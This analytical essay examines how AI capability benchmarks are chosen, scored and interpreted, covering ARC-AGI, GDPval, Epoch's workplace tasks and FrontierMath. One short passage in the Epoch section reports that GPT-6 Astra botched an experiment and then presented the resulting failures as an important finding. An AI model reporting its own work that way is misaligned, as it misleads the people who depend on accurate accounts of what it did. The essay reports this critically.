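ARC-AGI-2 kept the original test's format and assumed knowledge, but its puzzles required more reasoning. Aguilera Briones points out that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because the difficulty changed. He praises the foundation for announcing and justifying the change.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify. In some ways it is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the original puzzles were. In 2019 he criticised his own all-or-nothing marking and suggested letting test-takers experiment, then scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that by counting the actions a test-taker takes in an unfamiliar game.

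But the games also require abilities that the puzzles did not. The foundation lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and says that only modelling carries over from the earlier versions. In Chollet's formula, the goal of a task is given, whereas players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover it. The list of core knowledge now has a separate entry for physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and no longer has one for numbers.

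Results from July 2026 suggest that the change mattered. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% at the same setting it used for the ARC-AGI-3 games. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, and the way the foundation ran the games may explain part of the reversal.

The foundation still tests how efficiently systems learn new tasks, but it has changed the range of tasks. Chollet's definition allows this because scope is one of its inputs, but the three scores should not be placed on one scale as a result. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, will move further from the original puzzles. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas.

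### How much the setup contributes

A language model plays these games through a harness, which is software that sends it each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, which uses features designed by the model's developer, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and a condensed version of long conversations.

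| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the same games, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and loses to it with the adapter, so the harness determines which model comes first.

At launch, the foundation refused to use special harnesses for official scores, because a harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI then reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had greatly improved GPT-5.6's results. Since September, the foundation has published scores for both setups.

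The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It also contains no strategies for particular games. The standard harness is still useful for comparing developers' models under the same conditions.

More elaborate harnesses are harder to defend as tests of the model alone. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions and use it to plan. They got about 99% without retraining the models. But they used the public games, which are easier, and they reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better result. The foundation has shown that a harness can get 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

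The form of the input may matter too. People see a coloured picture, while models usually receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. Months earlier, the foundation had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception was not holding models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the usual format once it had the right strategy. That result shows that a model can succeed with this format, but the format could still make many games harder.

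### Cost, prior knowledge and narrow puzzles

Counting actions leaves out most of the cost of running a model, because the foundation doesn't count reasoning between moves as an action, however long it lasts. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. By cost, it was still far less efficient than a person, who was paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

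*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, likewise found that one system could be more than 1,000 times as efficient as another with similar accuracy. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that testers might want to count computation, time, energy or risk, but he considered information the most useful measure for research. The resources needed can also fall quickly. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.6% on a contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours.

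Prior knowledge is a more serious problem for the theory. Chollet admits that psychologists do not know exactly what knowledge people are born with, or whether his puzzles capture it. He also wrote that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so a strict tester would exclude them. A defender can reply that facts about history don't help anyone move a red square, but training on millions of similar puzzles would help, and action counts don't include that experience.

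The puzzles are also narrow. Aguilera Briones warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The foundation itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also says that GPT-6 Astra's result does not prove that the model is AGI.

Plain grids are a good choice because they keep out language and learned facts. A narrow test can still be useful if its results predict how well systems learn other things. Chollet expected a system that could solve ARC at a human level to be useful for many human tasks, partly because similar tests predict success in people. The history of IQ tests for computers shows that this evidence may not carry over to machines. Chollet called his expectation highly speculative and listed the lack of evidence that the test is valid among ARC's weaknesses.

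The way the foundation chooses tasks also limits what a low score means. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Website owners choose CAPTCHAs in a similar way, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticised CAPTCHAs as a basis for testing intelligence. A score near zero at launch is partly due to the designers having looked for tasks that machines could not do.

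### Hidden tests from animal research

Animal-AI takes its tasks from experiments on animals instead of human puzzles. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina launched it as a competition in 2019. The test-taker controls a simple agent in a three-dimensional arena and has to find food. The agent might need to go around a transparent barrier, or remember where food went after it rolled out of sight, which tests object permanence.

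The organisers gave developers the arena and the objects in it, but kept the tests secret. Developers could train an agent to move around and collect food, but not prepare it for the exact arrangement of walls, ramps and boxes. Animal researchers face a similar problem, because an animal that has practised a task may succeed through habit.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems from the competition. The two groups did about equally well on basic navigation, but the children were much better at detours and finding hidden objects. The systems date from 2019, so the results are a poor guide to current AI.

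Animal-AI covers some abilities that flat grids test poorly, such as finding a way around an obstacle in three dimensions. But it mainly measures whether earlier training transfers to new situations, and is less useful for measuring how quickly a system learns during the test. Only the individual tests are secret, so developers who know the arena and the kinds of experiment can build thousands of similar tests for practice, much as they can generate new ARC puzzles. The organisers also still had to decide which animal experiments to include.

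## Choosing tests by what the scores will be used for

A designer can start from a decision somebody has to make, such as whether to let a model do a company's bookkeeping, and choose tests that help with that decision. Tests based on lists of human abilities, randomly generated programs or unfamiliar puzzles start instead from an idea of what intelligence is.

### From a score to a decision

The view that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation and use comes largely from the American psychologist Samuel Messick, who set it out in 1989. Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, later described the case for using a score as a chain of four inferences, which Peh and colleagues summarise. The table applies the chain to an accountancy firm that gives a model ten sample tasks before deciding whether to let it do the firm's bookkeeping.

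| Inference | What the firm has to believe | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the work | The marker was impressed by neat formatting |
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on other tasks like these | The ten tasks happened to be easy |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well in the firm's daily work | Real invoices are incomplete or contradict one another |
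| Decision | That standard is high enough to hand over the work | A single serious mistake costs more than the firm saves |

Each inference needs its own evidence. Careful marking of ten tidy invoices cannot show how the model would cope with untidy ones.

Messick and Kane were writing about tests for people, but their view suggests that a battery of tests for machines should cover whatever the decision depends on and can leave out the rest.

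### One model, three decisions

Three groups assessing the same model can need quite different sets of tests. The accountancy firm wants to use the model for bookkeeping. The model's developer wants to know whether it exceeds a safety threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which the developer will not release a model without extra safeguards. A group of researchers wants to claim that the model has general intelligence.

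| | Bookkeeping | Safety threshold | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A sample of the firm's own work | Steps towards particular harms, such as evading human oversight | Many kinds of mental task, including some that nobody is paid to do |
| Conditions | The software, files and supervision the firm will use | The best tools and instructions that a determined user could supply | The same for the model and a large sample of people |
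| Most important result | How often the work needs no correction | Whether the model can ever succeed, and whether it tends to try | A profile of strengths and weaknesses |

The same success rate can also have opposite implications. A model that completes 2% of its tasks is useless as a bookkeeper. But if it has a 2% chance of success at a harmful task, a person who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

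1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A safety tester who reported only the average would make the model look harmless.

Examiners of doctors have had a related problem. Peh and colleagues cite results from one medical school where many candidates with high overall marks missed actions essential to patients' safety. Some licensing examinations therefore fail candidates who make certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. A firm might want the same rule when testing a model that could file a false tax return.

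Existing benchmarks serve some of these decisions much better than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities of concern under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% were about hallucination and 31.2% about reliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The analysis covered only public benchmarks, and developers have good reason to keep some safety tests private. But a high average on public benchmarks is no evidence that a model is below a threshold set for those capabilities.

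This approach works least well for claims that a system has general intelligence, because often no decision depends on them. If a contract gave a company new rights once AGI arrived, a test designer could ask what the parties wanted to protect and choose tests accordingly. Without such a purpose, the designer has to go back to arguments about what intelligence is.

### Batteries made from paid work

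OpenAI built the GDPval test battery to estimate how useful models could be at work before data on their actual use become available. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on computers.

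They identified those occupations using O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each job. A language model classified every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight for tasks that were relevant, important or frequent. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation graded a public set of 220 tasks by comparing a model's work with a professional's. They weren't told which was which, though some probably guessed because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

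In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

The selection rules are unusually clear, but they still involve choices. Occupations were selected partly for their total pay, but each has 30 tasks, so one with ten times the total pay of another counts no more in the full set. The 44 occupations are only about 5% of the 831 for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes an addition called GDPWorks, with 83 tasks from 36 further occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks typically involve six reference files, compared with one in GDPval's public set.

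GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that involve talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or handling personal data. Its prompts also supply context that an employee would often have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context, the model they tested did worse. So even if the marking is sound, the weakest step in using a GDPval score to make a decision about jobs is extrapolating from the test's tasks to the jobs themselves.

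Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other batteries of professional work. The best scores in February 2026 were very different.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects, mostly with visual results |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, with revisions to make them harder for models | Clients had paid freelancers to do them |
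| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Somebody who wanted to know how much office work AI could do in early 2026 could have quoted any of these figures. They differ partly because APEX-Agents is scored with a checklist, while the other two tests compare a model's work with a professional's. The tasks matter too, because models were worse at video and three-dimensional design than at writing reports, and they may have lacked suitable software for the freelance projects.

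The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen quickly, from 2.5% at the launch to 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects in which a model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Other designers reject GDPval's way of choosing work. *JobBench* uses tasks that people want AI to take over, so a reporter's test might involve checking facts against source documents. For its benchmark GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, in which it expects the most advanced models to have the greatest impact. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share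 of GDP, and they deliberately omit government and real estate.

Their choice is sensible for an investor who wants to follow the most advanced models, but it would be a poor one for a city council that wants help with its letters.

### Testing tasks or abilities

All these batteries test tasks, which Hernández-Orallo thinks is short-sighted because success at one task is weak evidence of what else a machine can do. Computers beat the best people at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to beat them at Go, using completely different methods. Robots have vacuumed floors for years without being able to clear a table.

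Employers rarely test people on every task in a job. They check a few skills and qualifications and take many other abilities for granted, such as understanding an instruction from the boss. This works because people who have those abilities can usually learn the tasks. An employer also couldn't test everything, since the European classification of occupations lists around 13,500 skills.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They follow the ability approach, comparing AI with people on nine scales, including language, social interaction, vision and manipulation. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to the full range of human ability. The first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but they described systems from late 2024. Governments can easily understand these levels, but an employer still needs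 to know which levels a particular job requires.

Testing with samples of the work requires less theory than testing abilities. Peh and colleagues report that work samples are among the better predictors of job performance in people, although estimates vary. As with any test made of realistic tasks, a dependable score requires many samples. An ability test could save much of that effort, but only if somebody has shown which abilities each task requires.

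### Rating what each question requires

Zhou and colleagues tried to provide that link with ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They rated the demands of each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Each level has a description and three examples so that different raters can apply the scale the same way.

One example is a question about a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, the test-taker has to understand that she falsely believes the marble is still in the basket. The question might get a 4 for understanding other minds but a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

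The battery has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings each, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A language model did most of the rating, after the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's. The researchers then gave the questions to each model and used its success rate at different levels of demand to estimate its abilities on the same scales.

In the simplest version, a model should answer a question if its ability a is at least as high as the demand d on every scale:

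aⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every scale j.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales. The model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing averages would lead us to expect success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

In practice, success is a matter of probability, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict it from the demand ratings. On unfamiliar tasks, this model predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of a question, which is the kind of evidence Kane's extrapolation step requires. The accountancy firm could rate its own tasks on the same scales to find out which models are worth trying before it pays anyone to mark the models' work.

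The method also reveals faults in a battery. Many of the benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability their designers wanted to measure, or also required other abilities. A designer can use the ratings to look for such gaps before the test goes into use.

But most of these questions are short texts with checkable answers. Keeping a firm's books for a month involves hundreds of small steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. We can't assume that predictions for single questions will carry over to that kind of work without testing them on it.

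### Two models level on an index but not at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Fable 5.2 did better on these tasks, averaging 82% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

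Epoch had run a similar round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of research. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index, whereas the later round found a large gap between models that tied on the index.

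The same two models also had different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics. On the version for software engineering, it scored 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1. A firm would therefore prefer a different model for mathematics than for programming.

The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because the tasks are few. Suppose there were 11, as in October, and that the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average difference would then be

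30/√11 ≈ 9 points,

so a gap of 17 would be a little under twice the standard error. A few different tasks could shrink it considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, so the result does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

Epoch's tasks are better evidence for its own decision than the index is, but the index is more useful for a first selection of models. In the October round, the models that anyone can download, which trail the leaders on many benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

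The percentages give the share of checklist items that a model's work satisfied, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every piece of work in the October round would have needed revision or been rejected.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report like that could meet most items on a checklist and still be misleading.

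Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now leave part of that work to AI. Removing the task keeps the test informative about what models cannot yet do, but the average score now understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. An estimate of that share would need to include the chart task.

### The preference for what is easy to mark

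Hong and colleagues suspect that benchmark scores have outpaced AI's economic effects partly because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. In Epoch's tests, models did best at coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to judge which experiment was worth running or what a reader needed to see in a chart. Testing only coding and data analysis would have given a much more favourable result.

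The preference also affects test batteries made up of real work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a marker can assess by looking or listening, which is why so many involve design, animation or music. Automatic marking can also fail. Caban reports that on one benchmark, programs that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

Caban proposes that losses of validity multiply. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what a tester wants to measure, the simulated users 80% and the marking 75%, the final score preserves at most

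0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Caban's formula is a useful warning that several modest faults can add up to a large one, but he presents it as a rule of thumb, not a proven result. Nobody has shown how to measure validity as a percentage, or that the three losses are independent.

Human marking is expensive and not very consistent either. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If they had simply been choosing between two equally likely outcomes, they would have agreed half the time by chance. The usual correction for chance gives

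(0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

Allowing for ties would change this figure somewhat. Caban recommends at least 0.67 on a similar scale for exploratory tests, and 0.80 when a score determines whether a system goes into use. Averaging over 220 tasks, with nine comparisons each, is much more dependable than relying on any single verdict, but it would not remove a preference most experts share, such as a liking for attractive slides.

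An automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. The grader is therefore useful for tracking progress, but it is a weaker basis for deciding to replace a department with AI. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for more evaluation by hand on realistic tasks. This seems right when much depends on the result. For example, a firm that wants to know whether a model gives good advice will usually have to ask a good adviser to assess it.

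### Usefulness and intelligence

Critics can reply that none of this measures intelligence. GDPval values a task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. If bookkeepers' wages halved, a model that could keep books would become half as valuable by this measure, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Usefulness also depends on law and custom. Hernández-Orallo points out that a machine might be able to do most of a doctor's work but never be allowed to.

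The objection is correct, but it applies only to people who use scores from paid work to measure intelligence. Patwardhan and colleagues want to anticipate economic effects, and wages are relevant to that. The accountancy firm also does not need to know whether its bookkeeper is intelligent in any deeper sense.

Today's jobs also use only some of people's abilities, and which ones they use changes over time. Hernández-Orallo notes that the skills a job requires depend on the society and economy of the time. AI speeds up the change, because people take on new tasks such as setting goals for machines and checking their work. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems score highly on these batteries, people will spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and verifying. A battery based on what accountants did in 2024 could then mostly test work that accountants no longer do.

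The sample is also partial. GDPval excludes physical work, and GDP leaves out most unpaid work. Caring for an elderly parent at home, for example, counts toward GDP if a paid nurse does it but not if a son or daughter does it unpaid, though few people would say that only the nurse's work takes intelligence.

How much these gaps matter depends on the decision. A firm that plans to use a model next month should test it on the work it will do. A ministry planning schools for the 2040s has more reason to look at abilities, because reasoning and language will probably still matter after particular jobs have disappeared. The ministry also needs evidence that those abilities lead to success at new work, and the best evidence so far, from ADeLe, concerns benchmark questions.

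Starting from the use helps less when there are too many uses to list. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know what millions of customers will ask of it. A test battery covering all their uses would need to weight them, perhaps by revenue, by the number of people affected or by the harm that a failure would cause. Weighting by revenue might make programming the largest part of the test, while weighting by harm would give more room to medical advice, even if hardly anyone paid for it.

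## Whether the set of tests can be fixed in advance

A designer of machine tests can fix in advance the tests themselves, the list of abilities they cover, or only the procedure for admitting new tests. An objection to fixing one of these may not apply to the others. School examinations have similar parts, which change at different speeds. Pupils get new questions every year, the syllabus lasts for several years, and the exam board's rules for writing and approving questions may last for decades.

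### Generality, stability and realism

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence and argue that testers need only the first. The first, generality, is that a system should do well at many different tasks. The second, stability, is that some fixed set of tasks can represent what we want from the system. The third, realism, is that intelligence is a real capacity inside the system that explains its success.

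They turn each assumption into a way of scoring a model M. Let f(M, t) be the model's result on task t, between 0 and 1, and let Q be a task distribution, meaning a set of tasks with a weight for each. The three scores are then

Generality = average of f(M, t) over Q,

Stability = F(results on a fixed set of tasks S),

Realism = average of gₜ(I(M)) over Q.

F is any agreed rule for combining results. I(M) is a list of k numbers that describes the model's underlying capacity, and gₜ converts those numbers into an expected result on task t.

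To show that generality does not depend on the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it can play all of them. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make conflicting demands.

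The example favours the first engineer, who knew about polo from the start. If the organisers added swimming, the first robot might fail as badly as the second. The example shows that preparing for every task helps, but the engineer has to know which tasks will come up.

Dhar and colleagues' argument about the third engineer is also too quick. They say that no finite list of numbers could capture the demands of the three sports, but three would be enough, one for the robot's skill at each sport. The realism score would then equal the generality score. A realist has to make the stronger claim that a few numbers can predict results on a great many tasks, and only data can show whether that is true.

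Dhar and colleagues have a better argument against realism, similar to Thomson's reply to Spearman. Results on different tasks may rise together because the tasks overlap, so a tester can measure how broadly a system performs without deciding what causes it. This seems right and is a good reason to keep the word "intelligence" out of a test report.

Generality may not be enough by itself. Dhar and colleagues say that the tester needs only "a diverse and representative sample of tasks at evaluation time", with no permanent core. But the sample has to represent some distribution of tasks, here Q, and they do not explain who should choose Q or how. If the tester uses the same Q every year, a fixed distribution replaces the fixed set of tasks, and some stability returns. If Q changes every year, a higher score could come from a better model or from easier tasks.

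They also argue that testing on n tasks with m questions each reduces the error in the score to about 1/√(nm). Their own derivation doesn't support this, because it has an error of about 1/√m within tasks and another of about 1/√n between tasks (ignoring constants). With ten tasks of 1,000 questions each, their final formula gives an error of 0.01, but the error between tasks alone is about 0.32, and more questions per task cannot reduce it. Examiners who assess people on realistic pieces of work have the same problem. Even the corrected calculation works only if the tester draws tasks at random from Q, and designers more often use the tasks they can get.

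Dhar and colleagues base their second measure of generality on how a system's success falls as tasks get harder. A system that fails only easy tasks can have the same average as one that fails only hard tasks, so they calculate how widely a system's successes spread along the scale of difficulty and define generality as one divided by that spread. Under their formula, a system that solves everything up to a difficulty of 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5. If the limit is 10 instead, generality is about 0.11, so the much weaker system counts as 32 times as general. The measure could at best supplement an average, and the average depends on Q.

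### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes the best-known case against treating any benchmark as a stand-in for general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* puppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms devoted to particular kinds of things, Grover finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

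Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it complete, and that people could still ask why its designers chose those tasks. One example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks built mostly from existing datasets. A high score is evidence about those nine tasks in the settings the data came from, and calling the benchmark "general" does not make the score evidence of anything broader.

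Their conclusion is right, mainly because nobody has a list of all mental tasks from which to draw a random sample. The finite size of a benchmark matters less. A poll of 1,000 people can represent millions of voters because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw names at random. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about general ability. It is much weaker against an accountancy firm's test of bookkeeping, because the firm can draw tasks at random from its own files.

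### How a good test wears out

Even a well-chosen test becomes less useful once developers know about it. This can happen quickly, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch developed it with more than 60 mathematicians because leading models were all doing well on older tests, and released it in November 2024. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, for which professors and postdoctoral researchers each turned weeks of research into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

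AI systems had solved all the FrontierMath Tier 4 mathematics problems at least once by September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site 量子位. The person who wrote the last problem to be solved said the model's solution was close to the intended one, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated.

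The rise from about 5% to 97.6% compares scores from two versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40%, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60%. The last column of the table shows the old scores divided by 0.6 to allow for this.

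| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Score after allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Old | About 5% | About 8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Old | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 38% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | – |

Progress was still very fast, but more than half of the apparent jump from 38% to 83% came from repairing the test. The revised version has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it got one wrong. A better model could beat it by only one problem, and that difference might be luck.

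Scores on a test can saturate because models have improved at mathematics or because developers have prepared for the test. Secret problems help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should have done better on those. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the hidden ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give no good evidence of training to the test, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

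Unforeseen abilities are another reason not to fix the tests in advance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that people mocked leading models a few years earlier because they could not reliably multiply. It then describes gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the big news of mid-2025, and reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who had fixed a set of arithmetic tests in 2023 would have seen full marks but learned nothing about these later abilities.

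A list of abilities is easier to fix in advance than the tests themselves. "Mathematics" could have stayed on the list while the tests under it changed from multiplication to research. But Burnell and colleagues think AI systems probably have mental processes that people lack, so some abilities may be missing from every current list. They call their own list of ten faculties a starting point.

### What people can do with an open list

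If the tests aren't fixed in advance, critics can add a harder one after every success, and a company can leave one out after every failure. Even with only ten tests, each side will usually find results that suit it. Suppose two models are equally good, each is equally likely to come first on any test, and the tests are independent. The chance that a given model leads on at least three of the ten is about 95%, so its developer can nearly always report three wins. Similarly, a system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will fail at least one 65% of the time, which gives a critic a failure to cite.

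Readers usually cannot tell whether a company chose which test results to report after seeing them. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but gave no result for GDPval, the company's own test of paid work. There may be an innocent explanation, but a company that had promised in advance to report GDPval would have had to explain the omission.

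Evaluators have the same freedom when they choose a definition. Aguilera Briones checked the claim that AGI has already arrived against five kinds of definition. The performance-based kind supported the claim, three others did not, and the economic kind was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Anyone who picks a definition after seeing the results can therefore pick one that gives the verdict they want.

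A fixed set of tests also makes it possible to measure how often a system succeeds, because failures are counted too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI's solutions to open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 unsolved problems from the 652 on a website devoted to questions posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. This low success rate, on a fixed list and a modest budget, is consistent with the announced successes, which show that AI can solve some famous problems.

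Even this list is becoming less useful as a test. By late October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, and the problem no longer tests whether they could have found it.

Adding a test after a machine passes an old one is sometimes right. Deep Blue's victory, for example, was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of broad ability. A critic who adds a test should say what the old one failed to measure and what result on the new one would count as success. Saying this beforehand makes it possible to show that the critic was wrong, which is the main advantage of fixing anything in advance.

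### How to link old scores to new ones

Replacing tests makes it hard to say how much models have improved. Psychometricians have long had the same problem with examinations that change every year. They solve it by repeating some questions from one version to the next, or by having some of the same people take both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to AI. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is

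score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α, the slope, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results.

In the next table, models X and Z have no test in common, but Y has taken both tests. Suppose both slopes are 0.1.

| | Old test | New test |
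|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | – |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | – | 73% |

X scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Y scores 88%, which puts it 20 points higher. Y scores 27% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 10 points above Y's capability. Z is 10 points above the new test, and therefore 40 points more capable than X.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the makers of IQ tests set the average at 100. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including some that leading models saturated long ago, because these connect older models to the rest. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model's ability is from the benchmark's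 difficulty.

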